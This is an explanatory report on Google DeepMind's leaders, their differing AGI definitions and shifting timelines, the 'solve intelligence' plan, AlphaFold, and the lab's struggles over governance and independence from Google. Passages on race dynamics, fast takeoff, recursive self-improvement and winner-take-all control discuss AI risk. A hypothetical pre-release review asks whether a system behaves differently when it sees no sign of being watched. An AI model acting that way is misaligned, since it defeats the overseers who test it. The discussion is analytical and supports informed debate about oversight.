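# Google DeepMind's leaders on building AGI first and on the dangers of racing to it

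## Who leads Google DeepMind, and what do they mean by AGI?

Google DeepMind is Google's artificial intelligence laboratory, based in London. It builds Gemini, the family of AI models behind Google's chatbot and a growing part of its search engine. It also has a long record in science, including AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, a problem that had occupied biologists for fifty years. Its founders set out to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which loosely means a machine with the mental range of a human being. The lab now competes to build AGI with other frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models of the day, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Chinese developers such as DeepSeek. DeepMind's leaders also warn that this competition is dangerous.

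### The people and the dates

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in 2010. Hassabis was a chess prodigy who designed video games as a teenager and later earned a doctorate in neuroscience. He shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in chemistry for AlphaFold and ran the lab until August 2026. Legg is the lab's chief AGI scientist. Suleyman has left and is now chief executive of Microsoft AI, as Gizmodo's *Google DeepMind Boss Demis Hassabis Steps Down From CEO Role* notes.

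Google bought DeepMind in 2014. ETV Bharat's *Google-Parent Alphabet Shakes Up AI Division, Demis Hassabis Becomes Company's Chief Scientist* (2026) cites press reports from the time that put the price at $650 million. In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other big AI research group, and put Hassabis in charge of the combined lab, as The Verge reported in *Google’s big AI push will combine Brain and DeepMind into one team*. In July 2026 Hassabis proposed a US-led body, funded mostly by industry, to test advanced models. He stepped down as head of the lab on 5 August.

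*The next chapter of our AI momentum* sets out the new arrangement in two memos to staff from Sundar Pichai and Demis Hassabis. Hassabis became chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company, and he still heads Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug-discovery firm. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who has been at DeepMind for 13 years and was previously its chief technology officer, now leads the lab as senior vice president and reports to Pichai, chief executive of both Google and Alphabet. Sergey Brin, who founded Google with Larry Page, sits on Alphabet's board.

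### Two definitions of AGI

Legg helped name AGI. A colleague, Ben Goertzel, was planning a book about machines that could do many different things, at a time when most AI systems did only one, and Legg suggested inserting the word "general" into "artificial intelligence". He meant it as the name of a field of study. People online soon began asking when AGI would arrive, as if it were a kind of object, and that use of the term needed a definition. In Google DeepMind's *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025), a podcast interview, he conceded that perhaps he should have defined it at the outset.

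Legg's current definition of AGI has levels. "Minimal AGI" is an artificial agent that can do at least "the kinds of cognitive things people can typically do". Legg argues that a lower bar would admit machines that fail at things we expect of almost anybody, while a much higher one would exclude many people. "Full AGI" can do everything human minds have managed, including developing new theories in physics and composing great symphonies. Beyond that is superintelligence, for which Legg says he has never found a definition without serious problems.

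Legg also has a test for minimal AGI. The system first attempts a few thousand tasks on which typical human performance is known, and a single failure disqualifies it. If it passes, a team of people who can look inside the system spends a month or two searching for any ordinary mental task it cannot do. If they find none, Legg would say that it is a minimal AGI for practical purposes.

Hassabis's definition of AGI requires much more. He gave the fullest version to Kantrowitz in an interview at Davos in January 2026, published in *Inside Google DeepMind’s AI Strategy*. He said AGI is a system with all the cognitive capabilities of humans, "and I mean all". It would have to come up with a new theory of physics, as Einstein did, or a new genre of art, as Picasso did, rather than just solve a hard equation. He also included the physical intelligence that athletes have, so his AGI is roughly Legg's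 full AGI plus physical abilities.

Suppose that a system released in 2028 can learn a new office job over several weeks, read any diagram, plan a trip and pick up a newly invented card game. Legg's team spends two months looking for failures and finds none, but the system has never produced a scientific idea that physicists found surprising. Legg would say that minimal AGI arrived in 2028. Hassabis would say that AGI had not arrived, and might keep saying so for years. Neither would be wrong about what the system can do. Legg says in the Google DeepMind podcast that when he questions people whose dates differ from his, he often finds that they agree with him about what will happen but use the word differently.

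Kantrowitz suggested to Hassabis that a system able to do all those things would already be a superintelligence. Hassabis disagreed, because individual humans have done each of them with an ordinary brain. He reserves "superintelligence" for feats no human brain can manage, such as thinking in fourteen dimensions. But no single person has matched the best human in every field. A machine that did would be more capable than anyone who has ever lived. Hassabis's definition makes that the minimum for AGI, and superintelligence may not be far beyond it.

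### The Einstein test

Hassabis considers invention the hardest part of his definition, and he has a thought experiment for it that he calls "my Einstein test". Reports differ on its details, but he described it himself in Y Combinator's *Demis Hassabis*, an interview in front of start-up founders in April 2026. The test, he said, is to train a system on what people knew up to 1901 and see whether it comes up with what Einstein did in 1905, including special relativity.

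The other version has later dates. The Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*, a Korean report from February 2026, quotes him in translation as proposing a cut-off of 1911 and asking for general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. The Free Press Journal (2026) repeated those dates in an October article about a new magazine profile of Hassabis, but Exame's *Demis Hassabis prevê IA com capacidades humanas em dois a três anos* (2026), also covering the profile, gave 1901 and 1905. He has most likely used both versions.

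The choice of year matters somewhat, because a machine with a 1911 library would already have special relativity and Einstein's first ideas about gravity and acceleration, so it would start closer to a harder theory. Hassabis's conclusion also changed. In the February version, a system that passed the test would be AGI. In April he made the weaker claim that such systems would then be on the verge of inventing something truly novel.

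The experiment would be awkward to run. Everything in print by 1901 is a small fraction of what a modern model trains on, so a model might fail because it had too little data, not because it lacked ability. A success would be invalid if even one later textbook had slipped into the training text. The test is more useful for showing what Hassabis thinks today's AI lacks. He makes the same point with the board game Go. In 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol, in part with a move that no expert had expected. Hassabis told the founders at Y Combinator that this was not enough, and that he wants a system that could invent Go from a short description of what a good game should be like.

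### When they expect it

Hassabis's predicted dates for AGI moved much closer during 2026. In December 2025 he told Axios that AGI was five to ten years away, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026), and he gave Kantrowitz the same range at Davos the next month. By May he was saying 2030, or possibly 2029, according to Axios' *DeepMind CEO*. In October, when he was the lab's chair and no longer its chief executive, he said two to three years, according to the WSJ Magazine profile, reprinted as Mint's *Why AI’s deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically*.

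Some of the movement has a technical explanation. At Davos, when Kantrowitz pressed him, Hassabis leaned towards thinking that AGI needed one or two more big innovations beyond scaling up existing methods. In April he put the odds that it would need them at about 50-50. The list of gaps had hardly changed: systems still could not keep learning after training, their long-term reasoning and memory were weak, and they were inconsistent from one task to the next. By May he was impressed by the progress of agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves. He also told Axios that he had been choosing "a little bit provocative" terms to make governments and economists pay attention. He meant phrases like "foothills of the singularity", not dates, but the remark is a reason to read the dates with some care.

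Accounts of Hassabis's earlier estimates conflict, mostly because the estimates date from different months. Mint reports that he estimated three to five years "earlier this year", which does not match what he said at Davos but does match what he said in the spring. The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says AGI will hit like ten industrial revolutions* reports that he then saw a "very good chance" of AGI within five years.

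Hassabis had already told Kantrowitz (2025), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis*, that AGI was three to five years away. He said this in January 2025, so he meant 2028 to 2030. His forecast then moved later, to somewhere between 2030 and 2036, before returning by October 2026 to 2028 or 2029, which falls within the range he gave 21 months earlier. "Nearer and nearer" is therefore a fair description of 2026 but not of the whole period. These shifts also make it hard to accept his claim in April 2026 that the estimate had not really changed since 2010, when Legg predicted that AGI would take twenty years.

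*Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis* (Marcus, 2026) compares the Davos interview with a talk at Stanford a few months later, where Hassabis said 2030 "plus or minus a year". Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of the AI industry's forecasts, accepts the Davos definition and sides with the Davos date. He expects no AGI this decade, for the reasons Hassabis himself listed. The two ranges overlap at 2031, but the middle of the forecast moved about three years earlier in less than half a year, and Marcus is right that the January definition would be very hard to meet by 2030. The Mint profile mentions only the cognitive range of the brain and leaves out the athletes. If Hassabis has quietly dropped the body from his definition, that alone would bring the date forward, since in January he thought robotics was still "way off".

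Legg's forecast has changed far less. In March 2024 he stood by an older prediction of a 50-50 chance by 2028, according to ITPro Today's *DeepMind Co-founder* (2024). In December 2025 he gave the same odds for minimal AGI and expected full AGI three to six years later, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*. Counting from 2028, that is 2031 to 2034, which is close to Hassabis's forecast that month once their different definitions are taken into account. By October 2026 Hassabis expected the more demanding kind of AGI at about the time Legg had forecast for minimal AGI.

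### Four terms for the race

If several companies expect AGI within a few years, they may face *race dynamics*, the pressure on each developer to move faster and spend less on safety because its rivals might. For example, a lab might want two more months to check whether its new model would help somebody make a biological weapon, but launch early because it hears that a competitor will launch next week, even though both companies might have preferred the longer test. In the Google DeepMind podcast, Legg says that if global competition makes it impossible to stop superintelligence from being developed, people need to think very hard about how to make it ethical.

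*Winner-take-all* is the claim that whoever reaches AGI first gains most of the value or power that AGI brings, and keeps it. For example, the first lab might set a hundred thousand copies of its system to work on new chips, new drugs and the next model. By the time a second lab reached AGI a year later, the first would have the patents, the customers and a better system.

*Takeoff* is the passage from human-level AI to something far beyond it. In a fast takeoff, a system that matches a good researcher in March is doing physics that nobody can follow by June. In a slow one, the same progress takes ten or fifteen years, long enough for parliaments to pass laws and then amend them. Legg treats the speed as an open question, though he is confident that human intelligence is not the upper limit. He points out that a brain runs on about 20 watts, while a data centre can draw 200 megawatts, and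 that signals travel at around 30 metres per second in the brain, but at the speed of light in a machine. He also compares size and signalling frequency, and counts an advantage for machines of six to eight orders of magnitude on each of the four measures. This is a good argument that AI could go far beyond human intelligence, but it is very weak evidence about how quickly that would happen.

*Recursive self-improvement* means AI systems helping to build better AI systems, which then do the same. In May 2026 Hassabis told Axios that the industry had reached a "soft" form of it, in which coding agents make human engineers much more productive. In the full form, a model would design, train and check its own successor without engineers. He said all the leading labs were focused on this, and that it brought risks as well as gains in speed.

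People who expect a fast takeoff usually think recursive self-improvement will cause it. A fast takeoff could turn a three-month lead into an enormous one, which makes a winner-take-all outcome more plausible. A lab that expects such an outcome has a strong reason to cut the two-month test short.

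## What was the plan behind "solve intelligence, then use it to solve everything else"?

In 2010 Hassabis pitched Britain's few venture capital firms a two-step business plan to solve intelligence and then use it to solve everything else. "And people were quite confused," he recalled at Stanford, in a conversation that McDowell (2026) published in June. "But we really meant it." He and his co-founders used "solve intelligence" to mean building AGI, ideally while learning how minds work. The "everything else" he had in mind was chiefly science and medicine, including large questions such as the nature of time.

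The wording of the pitch comes from later retellings, but Hassabis also gave a conference talk in August 2010, which Hodson's *DeepMind and Google* describes. He argued that AGI researchers should borrow the brain's broad methods of processing information but not its physical wiring. He said recent brain-imaging studies showed that the brain replays experiences during sleep and derives general principles from them. DeepMind's first game-playing program later used a version of this idea by storing its past moves and learning from them repeatedly.

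DeepMind had a couple of million dollars, and its founders took no salary. Peter Thiel, the co-founder of PayPal, invested partly because the bet was so contrarian, according to *Book review*, a LessWrong post about Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Hassabis. By late 2012 Thiel was unwilling to invest more because he found DeepMind too expensive and too mainstream.

The founders also had a timetable of about twenty years. Legg arrived at this forecast by extrapolating the growth of computing power and the improvement of algorithms, as Hassabis explained in an interview transcribed in Versolexis' *Demis Hassabis why AGI is bigger than the industrial revolution*. The plan needed many computers, and Hassabis says this was the main reason he thought selling to Google would speed things up.

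### How the wording changed

In the years after the sale, Hassabis liked to call DeepMind an Apollo programme for AI, after NASA's effort to land people on the moon. He did so at a Google event in 2015, where he said he had 100 researchers with PhDs working on the problem, IBTimes UK reported. He repeated the comparison in a February 2016 lecture, which the University of Oxford (2016) published. Falling Walls' *How Deep Learning Can Give Birth to General Artificial Intelligence*, written by the organisers of another talk, uses the comparison alongside the mission sentence.

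The Apollo comparison suits a large team of specialists with one goal that outsiders think is decades away. But Apollo's goal was the moon landing itself, while DeepMind's plan expects most of the benefit to come after AGI is built. Apollo was also a race against the Soviet Union, which makes it an awkward model for a man who says he was already worried about a race to AGI at the time.

The company's official wording became milder. A profile on the careers site Escape the City, written some time after the sale, changed the second half to "Use it to make the world a better place." In September 2022 DeepMind (2022) gave its mission as "to solve intelligence, to advance science and benefit humanity". When Hassabis announced the merger with Google Brain in April 2023, in a post by Google DeepMind (2023), he wrote about AI helping to solve humanity's biggest challenges and about products that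 would transform industries. By 2025 the page *Finding humour in AI* on the lab's website gave the mission as "to build AI responsibly to benefit humanity".

The 2010 sentence described a plan to build the general system first and then apply it. Almost any AI company could use the 2025 sentence, which suits a lab that releases products at every stage. Companies rewrite their mission statements for many reasons, so the new wording is weak evidence that anyone's aims had changed. Hassabis, at least, has not dropped the plan. He repeated the old sentence in Fortune's *How Demis Hassabis is leading Google through an innovator’s dilemma* (2026), and he said at Stanford that the lab might go back to using it word for word.

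### The argument

The plan assumes that intelligence is general, that a general learning system can start on games and then move to real problems, and that much of science is a kind of search that such a system could speed up.

Hassabis cites the human brain as evidence that intelligence is general. In *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), a published conversation with a senior Google executive, he points out that minds evolved for hunting and gathering invented the scientific method and built telescopes and jets. He was a student when the chess computer Deep Blue played Garry Kasparov, and Kasparov impressed him more because he could compete with the machine on equal terms and also speak five languages and drive a car.

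Hassabis also makes a theoretical argument based on the Turing machine, an idealised computer that can carry out any computation given unlimited time and memory. He argues that if the brain is roughly a Turing machine, it could in theory learn anything computable, and he expects the same of the systems that labs are building. But a machine that can run any program may still be unable to find the right one by learning. A laptop is roughly a Turing machine too, and it can't do anything clever until somebody writes the right program.

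The brain is much better evidence, but it could still be misleading. Its seemingly general ability might be a large collection of separate skills, each of which engineers would have to reproduce. Or the generality might come less from any single brain than from thousands of years of accumulated culture. Hassabis himself accepts that any finite system has to specialise somewhat, because of the "no free lunch" theorem, which holds, roughly, that no learning method is the best at every possible problem.

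Games came next because they are self-contained, they have a score, and a program can play them millions of times without hurting anyone. DeepMind used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. Researchers had mostly tried it on toy problems. The company began with Pong, the Atari bat-and-ball game, and gave its program, DQN, only the 20,000 or so pixels on the screen. Hassabis remembers that DQN could not win a point for somewhere between two and six months. It kept losing 21-0 while the money ran out, and he wondered whether the company was ten or twenty years too early. Then DQN won a point, and later whole games. Google DeepMind says on its website that DQN eventually learned 49 Atari games, each from scratch.

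This part of the plan would fail if the learning relied on the features that make games convenient. A doctor gets no running score and cannot replay the same patient a million times. The record is mixed. DeepMind did apply its methods to other problems, including video compression and the discovery of faster computer algorithms. But today's most general systems became general mainly by learning language from the internet, rather than by playing games. They did not have to act in any world, real or simulated, and Hassabis said at Stanford that this was probably the only scientific surprise of the last fifteen years. The LessWrong review of Mallaby's book adds that in about 2019 DeepMind underestimated how far models would improve through scale alone, and fell behind for a while. Developers do still use reinforcement learning to tune these models with human feedback.

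The claim about science is the most specific of the three. Hassabis looks for problems with a space of possible answers too large to check one by one, and with enough data, or a good enough simulator, for a system to learn the structure of that space. The problem must also have a clear quantity to maximise or minimise, such as the score in a game or the energy of a folding protein. Among these problems he prefers what he calls root nodes, whose solution opens new branches of research. He expects many natural systems to qualify because cells, mountains and orbits have stable structures that lasted over time, so there should be some pattern to learn.

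Faster search will not help science much if progress is mostly held up by something else. That could be slow experiments or the choice of question, which Hassabis calls the hardest part of science and says current AI cannot do. The question "what is time?" also has no score to maximise. His conditions describe the problems on which specialised AI already works. Solving the rest of "everything else" depends on a future AGI having the kind of inventiveness he tests for with Einstein, and success at Go or protein folding is poor evidence that it will.

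### How AlphaGo and AlphaFold work

Deep Blue judged chess positions by rules that experts had written and searched through vast numbers of continuations. That approach never worked for Go, where every piece is worth the same, strong players rely heavily on pattern and intuition, and there are about 10¹⁷⁰ possible positions. AlphaGo used neural networks that had learned which moves were plausible and which positions were promising, and it searched only the continuations they rated highly. If each position allows 250 moves, looking four moves ahead means checking 250⁴ sequences, almost four billion. If the network narrows the choice to five sensible moves each time, only 5⁴, or 625, sequences remain, and the program can look much further ahead.

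Hassabis says DeepMind started AlphaFold as soon as the team came home from the match against Lee Sedol in 2016. Scientific American's *DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team. Here’s why scientists aren’t alarmed* dates the start to 2018. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein does. An average protein could fold in roughly 10³⁰⁰ ways. Biologists had spent decades working out about 150,000 structures in the laboratory, often taking years over one.

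DeepMind trained AlphaFold on those structures and on the amino acid sequences of many more proteins. The sequences help because proteins have relatives in other species, and if two positions in the chain tend to change together across those relatives, they probably touch in the folded shape. AlphaFold predicts a structure within seconds and marks which parts are reliable. It resembles AlphaGo only loosely. AlphaGo plays out possible continuations before each move, while AlphaFold goes from sequence to shape without trying out alternatives in that way, because nearly all of the work of narrowing down the possible shapes happens during training.

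The second version of AlphaFold dominated the 2020 Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP), a contest in which teams predict protein structures that laboratories have determined but not yet released. Hassabis describes its precision as atomic, the level at which experimentalists find a prediction useful. John Moult, the computational biologist who co-founded the contest, said that year that AlphaFold had "largely solved" the problem. DeepMind then spent a year predicting the structures of all 200 million or so proteins known to science, more than 1,300 for every structure biologists had found by experiment, and released them free through the European Bioinformatics Institute. Hassabis says three million researchers in 190 countries have used AlphaFold, including some working on neglected tropical diseases for which drug companies see no market.

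"Largely solved" refers to the contest's problem, and biology has harder ones. Many proteins switch between several shapes as they work, and researchers still struggle to predict those shapes or how other molecules will bind to the proteins. AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, predicts how pairs of molecules interact, and Hassabis hopes to eventually simulate a whole cell.

Isomorphic Labs is trying to turn all this into medicines. Hassabis told Fortune that a drug takes about ten years to go from target to market, and that only around 10% succeed. He wants to do almost all the searching by computer and use the laboratory only to check the results. In February 2026 Isomorphic had 17 drug programmes, and partnerships with Eli Lilly and Novartis. Some of its cancer drugs were in early pre-clinical tests, and he hoped to move towards clinical trials by the end of the year.

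Faster search can shorten drug discovery, but the trials that follow have to be done in people, which limits how fast they can go. Suppose a drug needs four years of discovery and six years of trials. If AI cuts discovery to four months, the whole process still takes more than six years, a saving of a little over a third. Better-designed drugs might also fail less often, which could matter more than the time saved.

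### Would specialised systems have been enough?

AlphaFold delivered part of the plan's second step before anyone had completed the first. It changed biology even though it cannot hold a conversation or play Go, which raises the question of why anyone should build AGI at all. Scientists could use separate systems for batteries, fusion and vaccines instead of one machine that can do everything. A protein predictor raises few of the worries that come with a system able to act by itself across the whole range of human work.

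Hassabis partly agrees. He said at Stanford that there should be twenty AlphaFolds. He would have researchers build AGI slowly and carefully, perhaps getting there ten years later, and "break off bits" of the work along the way to make specialised tools that cure diseases. His example is AlphaFold, which is specialised for proteins but uses many of the ideas behind general systems.

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks AGI research distracts from useful science, but it does not show that science needs AGI. The cures are not a reason to hurry to build AGI if the world can have them while delaying it another ten years.

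A better reply comes from the original plan, in which Hassabis chose to build a general tool because there were too many big questions for one lifetime and specialised systems have to take them one at a time. Each specialised system needs a team of experts, a clear objective and a lot of data, and most problems have nothing like the 150,000 protein structures available to AlphaFold. AlphaFold also can't decide what to work on next. A sceptic could say that human scientists already choose their problems well enough, and don't need an AGI to identify diseases such as cancer as important. The case for AGI is therefore much stronger for someone who wants to answer fundamental questions, such as what time is, than for someone who mainly wants new medicines.

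### Why Google broke up the AlphaFold team

In late July 2026 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had dissolved the AlphaFold team. Some headlines went further, such as *Google shuts down its Nobel-prize winning AlphaFold project* (Moon, 2026), but the public database and the prediction server are still running. The Decoder's *Deepmind dismantles its AlphaFold team as key authors leave for Anthropic* reported that most of the original authors had moved to other projects over the previous year and almost a quarter had left. Those who stayed went to work on Gemini, enzyme design, fusion and genomics, or transferred to Isomorphic. John Jumper, who shared the Nobel Prize with Hassabis, left for Anthropic with two colleagues.

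DeepMind confirmed the moves and said they reflected its evolving scientific priorities. Pushmeet Kohli, who leads its science work, described a change in strategy, according to 凤凰网科技's *专注Gemini 谷歌解散AI系统AlphaFold团队* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Financial Times story. For nine years, he said, the strategy had been to take on major scientific challenges, with a clear goal for each project. The lab now concentrates on Gemini-powered systems that assist scientists and will eventually automate parts of their research.

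This is a sharp turn away from the strategy that made the lab famous, as The Decoder says, but it is closer to what Hassabis pitched in 2010, which was to build the general system first and solve the scientific problems afterward. Competition also played a part. Earlier in the year, Jumper and one of the colleagues who left with him had joined an internal team that Google set up to catch up with Anthropic and OpenAI in coding. Scientific American also mentions reports of friction inside Google over giving AlphaFold away, because it brought prestige but little direct revenue.

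Outside biologists took the news calmly. Moult said DeepMind had picked a problem on which it could clearly tell whether it had succeeded, and that it had. Debora Marks of Harvard Medical School, whose group helped lay the groundwork for AlphaFold, said she would have done the same. Other groups have already built their own versions.

### What the plan implies about being first

"We wanted to be the first company to build artificial general intelligence," Hassabis told Fortune. That goal makes sense given the plan, because an AGI could be used on every kind of problem, while AlphaFold works on only one family of them. The first company to build an AGI would be the only one with such a tool until someone else built one.

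But the plan does not strictly require DeepMind to come first. If another lab built AGI safely and let every scientist use it, step two would work just as well. Being first matters if you doubt the other lab would be careful or share its AGI, or if you want the profits.

Hassabis gave AlphaFold away, which is some evidence that he would share the benefits of AGI, but his reasons do not carry over easily. He said at Stanford that DeepMind alone could have explored only a small part of what biologists might do with the structures. An AGI could do much of that follow-up research itself, running as many copies as its owner's computers allowed, so the owner would need three million outsiders far less. He also felt that DeepMind owed something to the structural biologists whose public data had trained the system. But Gemini also learned from public text, and Google keeps it proprietary. Hassabis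 told the same audience that it would be wrong for a few companies or nations to keep the benefits of AGI, and that the world still needed concrete answers about how to spread them.

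## Did the founders expect one laboratory to build AGI, and who was to control it?

Hassabis initially hoped that one safety-conscious laboratory would build AGI and decide what it would be allowed to do. The journalist Sebastian Mallaby, author of the 2026 Hassabis biography *The Infinity Machine*, discussed this hope on the podcast Hidden Forces as the "singleton" scenario. In this scenario, the lab develops AGI on behalf of all humanity and makes sure it is safe before releasing it.

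The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the same word for a world with one supreme decision-maker. A lab could be the only one building AGI and still obey a government. But if the first AGI gave its owner a decisive advantage over everyone else, that lab might also become the supreme decision-maker, which DeepMind's rivals came to fear.

It is hard to tell how firmly the founders believed in a single project. Mallaby tells the story with hindsight, and Hassabis says he wanted to be first, which is different from wanting to be alone. The difference hardly mattered in 2010. Hassabis told Fortune that nobody was talking about AI then, so DeepMind had few competitors. People who knew the company in its early years remember a ten-year plan to build an agent with the thinking power of a rodent. On that timetable, DeepMind had little reason to worry about a competitor three months behind.

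The founders' behaviour is better evidence. They asked Google for unusual promises in 2014 and then spent years trying to loosen its control over DeepMind. Hassabis also turned down OpenAI's proposal that the two labs work together once either came close to AGI. These choices make more sense if the founders thought their lab would probably be the one with AGI than if they expected it to be one of six labs that had it.

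### How the last stage was supposed to go

Hassabis also thought that as AGI came near, the lab should stop pushing the performance of its systems and gather leading scientists to examine what it had built. He wanted this pause to last until the testers had caught up. Normally they are always behind, because a developer tests a model for a few weeks or months while its engineers are already working on a bigger one.

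In a hypothetical scenario set in 2030, the lab has a system that can do most of a researcher's job. The lab freezes it and cancels the next training run. Mathematicians, neuroscientists and computer scientists then spend a year studying how the system reaches its decisions, whether it behaves differently when it has no sign of being watched, and what a thief could do with it. The lab continues only if they are satisfied.

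This depends heavily on the lab being far ahead of its competitors. With a three-year lead, it could spend a year examining its system and still be well ahead. But a competitor only three months behind would catch up and then pull ahead during that year, and by the end of it the most capable system in the world would be one the scientists had never seen.

The lab would also have to notice that AGI was near. Legg and Hassabis could look at the same system and disagree, one calling it AGI and the other thinking AGI was still years away. In a fast takeoff, the lab might have only a few weeks in which it would be right to stop.

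Then somebody would need the authority to stop the work. A year without a better model could cost the lab's owner billions, and scientists invited by the lab can advise against continuing but cannot forbid it. Hassabis and his board could have made that decision at an independent DeepMind, but inside Google he would need the company's consent or a contract that removed the need for it.

### What Google promised in 2014

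The founders tried to get such protection when they sold the company. Efrati (2014), in *Google Beat Facebook for DeepMind, Creates Ethics Board*, reported on 26 January that Google had agreed to set up an ethics board to guard against abuse of DeepMind's technology. He cited two people familiar with the deal and called the step unusual. According to *Book review*, the LessWrong post about Mallaby's biography, Suleyman was the keenest of DeepMind's leaders to press Google for an ethics and safety board.

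Hassabis also obtained a pledge that nobody would ever use DeepMind's AI for military purposes or weapons, as TIME's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military* recounts.

DeepMind's founders were in a strong position to ask for all this. Facebook had offered more money than Google, according to Fortune, so the founders could have turned Google down before signing.

The military pledge was a simple rule, and outsiders could often tell whether Google was keeping it, because journalists find out about military contracts. An ethics board is harder to judge. It might be able to block a project, or only to comment on it. Its members might see the research as it happens, or hear about it afterwards from the people they are supposed to supervise. DeepMind declined to reveal who sat on the board, so the public could not assess the members' independence.

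The board met once, in 2015, so it could not have followed research that changes every few months or supervised anything like the year-long examination Hassabis had in mind.

The military pledge lasted longer, but it is gone too. By 2025, TIME reported, Google was selling services that included DeepMind's AI to the militaries of several countries, among them the United States and Israel. TIME's explanation is that AGI needs huge amounts of computing power, which only a few companies have, so Google has more leverage over Hassabis than he might like to admit.

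That explanation fits the ethics board as well. After the sale, Google owned the company, paid the researchers and supplied the computers. The founders could complain, or resign and start again without any of those things. They had no practical way to enforce Google's promise, so it wasn't worth much, however sincerely both sides meant it at the time.

### The attempts to win independence

The founders then tried to change who owned or governed DeepMind. Their first opportunity came in 2015, when Google reorganised itself under a new parent company, Alphabet, that could own separate businesses alongside the search engine. Hassabis wanted DeepMind to become one of these businesses, as Google's self-driving car project, now called Waymo, soon did.

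People familiar with the talks say that senior Alphabet executives refused, including Ruth Porat, now the company's president. The executives argued that AI was too important to Google's strategy. They also pointed out that Waymo could expect to sell to many customers, while DeepMind's only customer was Google.

Hassabis kept seeking independence from Google, and at a staff retreat in Scotland in 2017, he and DeepMind's other leaders announced that they planned to break away. People aware of his efforts say that he looked for achievements that would raise DeepMind's standing and help its case, and that he told staff to choose problems big enough to win a Nobel Prize. Google says a Nobel was never an end in itself.

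The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that DeepMind's effort to win autonomy from Alphabet was over. Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent* (2021) quotes the Journal's explanation that the founders had sought, among other ideas, a legal structure like those used by nonprofit groups, because they believed that no single company should control AI as powerful as the kind they were researching. Singh (2021), in *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?*, adds that DeepMind's leaders also proposed a partial spinout, and that Alphabet called off the talks in late April. Hassabis told staff on a video call.

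These arrangements would have protected the final pause to very different degrees. Suppose again that Hassabis stops work for a year in 2030. If DeepMind is a separate Alphabet business, Alphabet still owns all of it and can appoint somebody who will restart the work. After a partial spinout, Google might hold, say, 40% of the shares, so it could not give orders alone, but the other shareholders would want a return on their money too. In a nonprofit, nobody owns shares, and the directors have to serve the organisation's stated purpose, which could include safety. Even then, Google could refuse to supply more computers.

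Money was a problem for all of them. In the five years to 2024, DeepMind recorded more than $7.8 billion in revenue, all of it from other parts of Alphabet, and used more than $9.6 billion of Google's capital for operating expenses. An independent DeepMind would have needed outside income, and the company had explored one possible source, using AI for financial trading. It discussed the idea with BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, then worked on it alone with more than 20 researchers and engineers until the project quietly ended. There is no sign that Hassabis saw trading as a way to pay for independence, and former colleagues say his attention was elsewhere.

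Google's reasons for refusing DeepMind independence in 2015 also grew stronger with time. The founders wanted independence because they expected AI to become extremely powerful, but if they were right, DeepMind was also becoming extremely valuable to Alphabet. DeepMind's best chance of winning independence was before it had shown what it could do, but it had already sold itself to Google by then.

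Instead of independence, DeepMind got a new ethics board to review its research and how it was used. Senior Google executives would hold most of the seats. Such a board might well catch an embarrassing product or a careless experiment, since executives want to avoid those too. It is much less likely to side with DeepMind against Google when a delay would be expensive for Google, because most of its members work there.

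Hassabis refused to move to California, despite pressure, and insisted on running the lab from London. Infobae's *Sebastian Mallaby advirtió que la humanidad atraviesa un momento de peligro* (2026) reports this from Chatham House's *We are at a moment of peril with AI* (2026), an interview Mallaby gave in September. Being eight time zones from Google's headquarters may have helped DeepMind keep its own culture, but it gave the lab no legal right to refuse an order. Mallaby describes the change of leadership in August as the end of the era in which a major AI lab operated from London. Kavukcuoglu, who now runs DeepMind, works at Google's headquarters in Mountain View.

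### What the rivals feared

While DeepMind's founders were asking how to keep a single company from controlling AGI, people outside were asking how to stop DeepMind from doing so. Some of the outsiders' emails have become public through Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI over its corporate structure. Musk had invested about $8 million in DeepMind in 2013, which he has said was a way to keep an eye on progress in AI.

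In 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up programme Y Combinator, proposed a new lab to Musk. He argued that if AGI was coming anyway, it would be better for someone other than Google to build it first. Altman, Musk and several AI researchers founded OpenAI as a nonprofit late that year.

Musk wrote in a 2016 email to OpenAI's leaders that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be "really bad news" if DeepMind won. He believed that it wanted to build "one mind to rule the world". Other emails in the case raise the fear that Hassabis could use AGI to make himself a dictator.

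These claims come from DeepMind's competitors, and Musk has since founded another rival, xAI. An alarming description of DeepMind was also useful to anyone trying to raise money or recruit researchers for an alternative. The emails are decent evidence of what OpenAI's founders said to each other before any of them was preparing for a trial, but they are very little evidence of what Hassabis wanted.

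But part of the worry would apply to anyone in Hassabis's position. If one lab builds AGI and the winner does take all, the person who directs that lab will have enormous power without having been elected. Even if he used it well, everyone else would be relying on his good intentions and those of whoever replaced him. DeepMind's founders had said much the same about Google.

Former employees say that several DeepMind researchers left for OpenAI because they thought AI would be safer in a nonprofit than in a unit of a for-profit company. They also say that these researchers copied some of DeepMind's plans, which OpenAI disputes. DeepMind was still negotiating for a nonprofit-style structure when OpenAI opened as a nonprofit.

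### How much did DeepMind do to create OpenAI?

At Davos in January 2026, Fortune suggested to Hassabis that Musk and Altman had joined forces because they feared a Google monopoly after Google bought DeepMind. He didn't deny it. "I guess there's all these sort of butterfly effects that happen," he said. He then said that AlphaGo's victory in 2016 had started the modern AI era, including for OpenAI, whose founders had watched the match and "wanted a piece of that action".

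AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol can't be the reason OpenAI was founded, because it took place in March 2016, about three months after OpenAI opened. The match may well have made OpenAI more ambitious or made it easier for the lab to raise money, and Hassabis may have meant only that.

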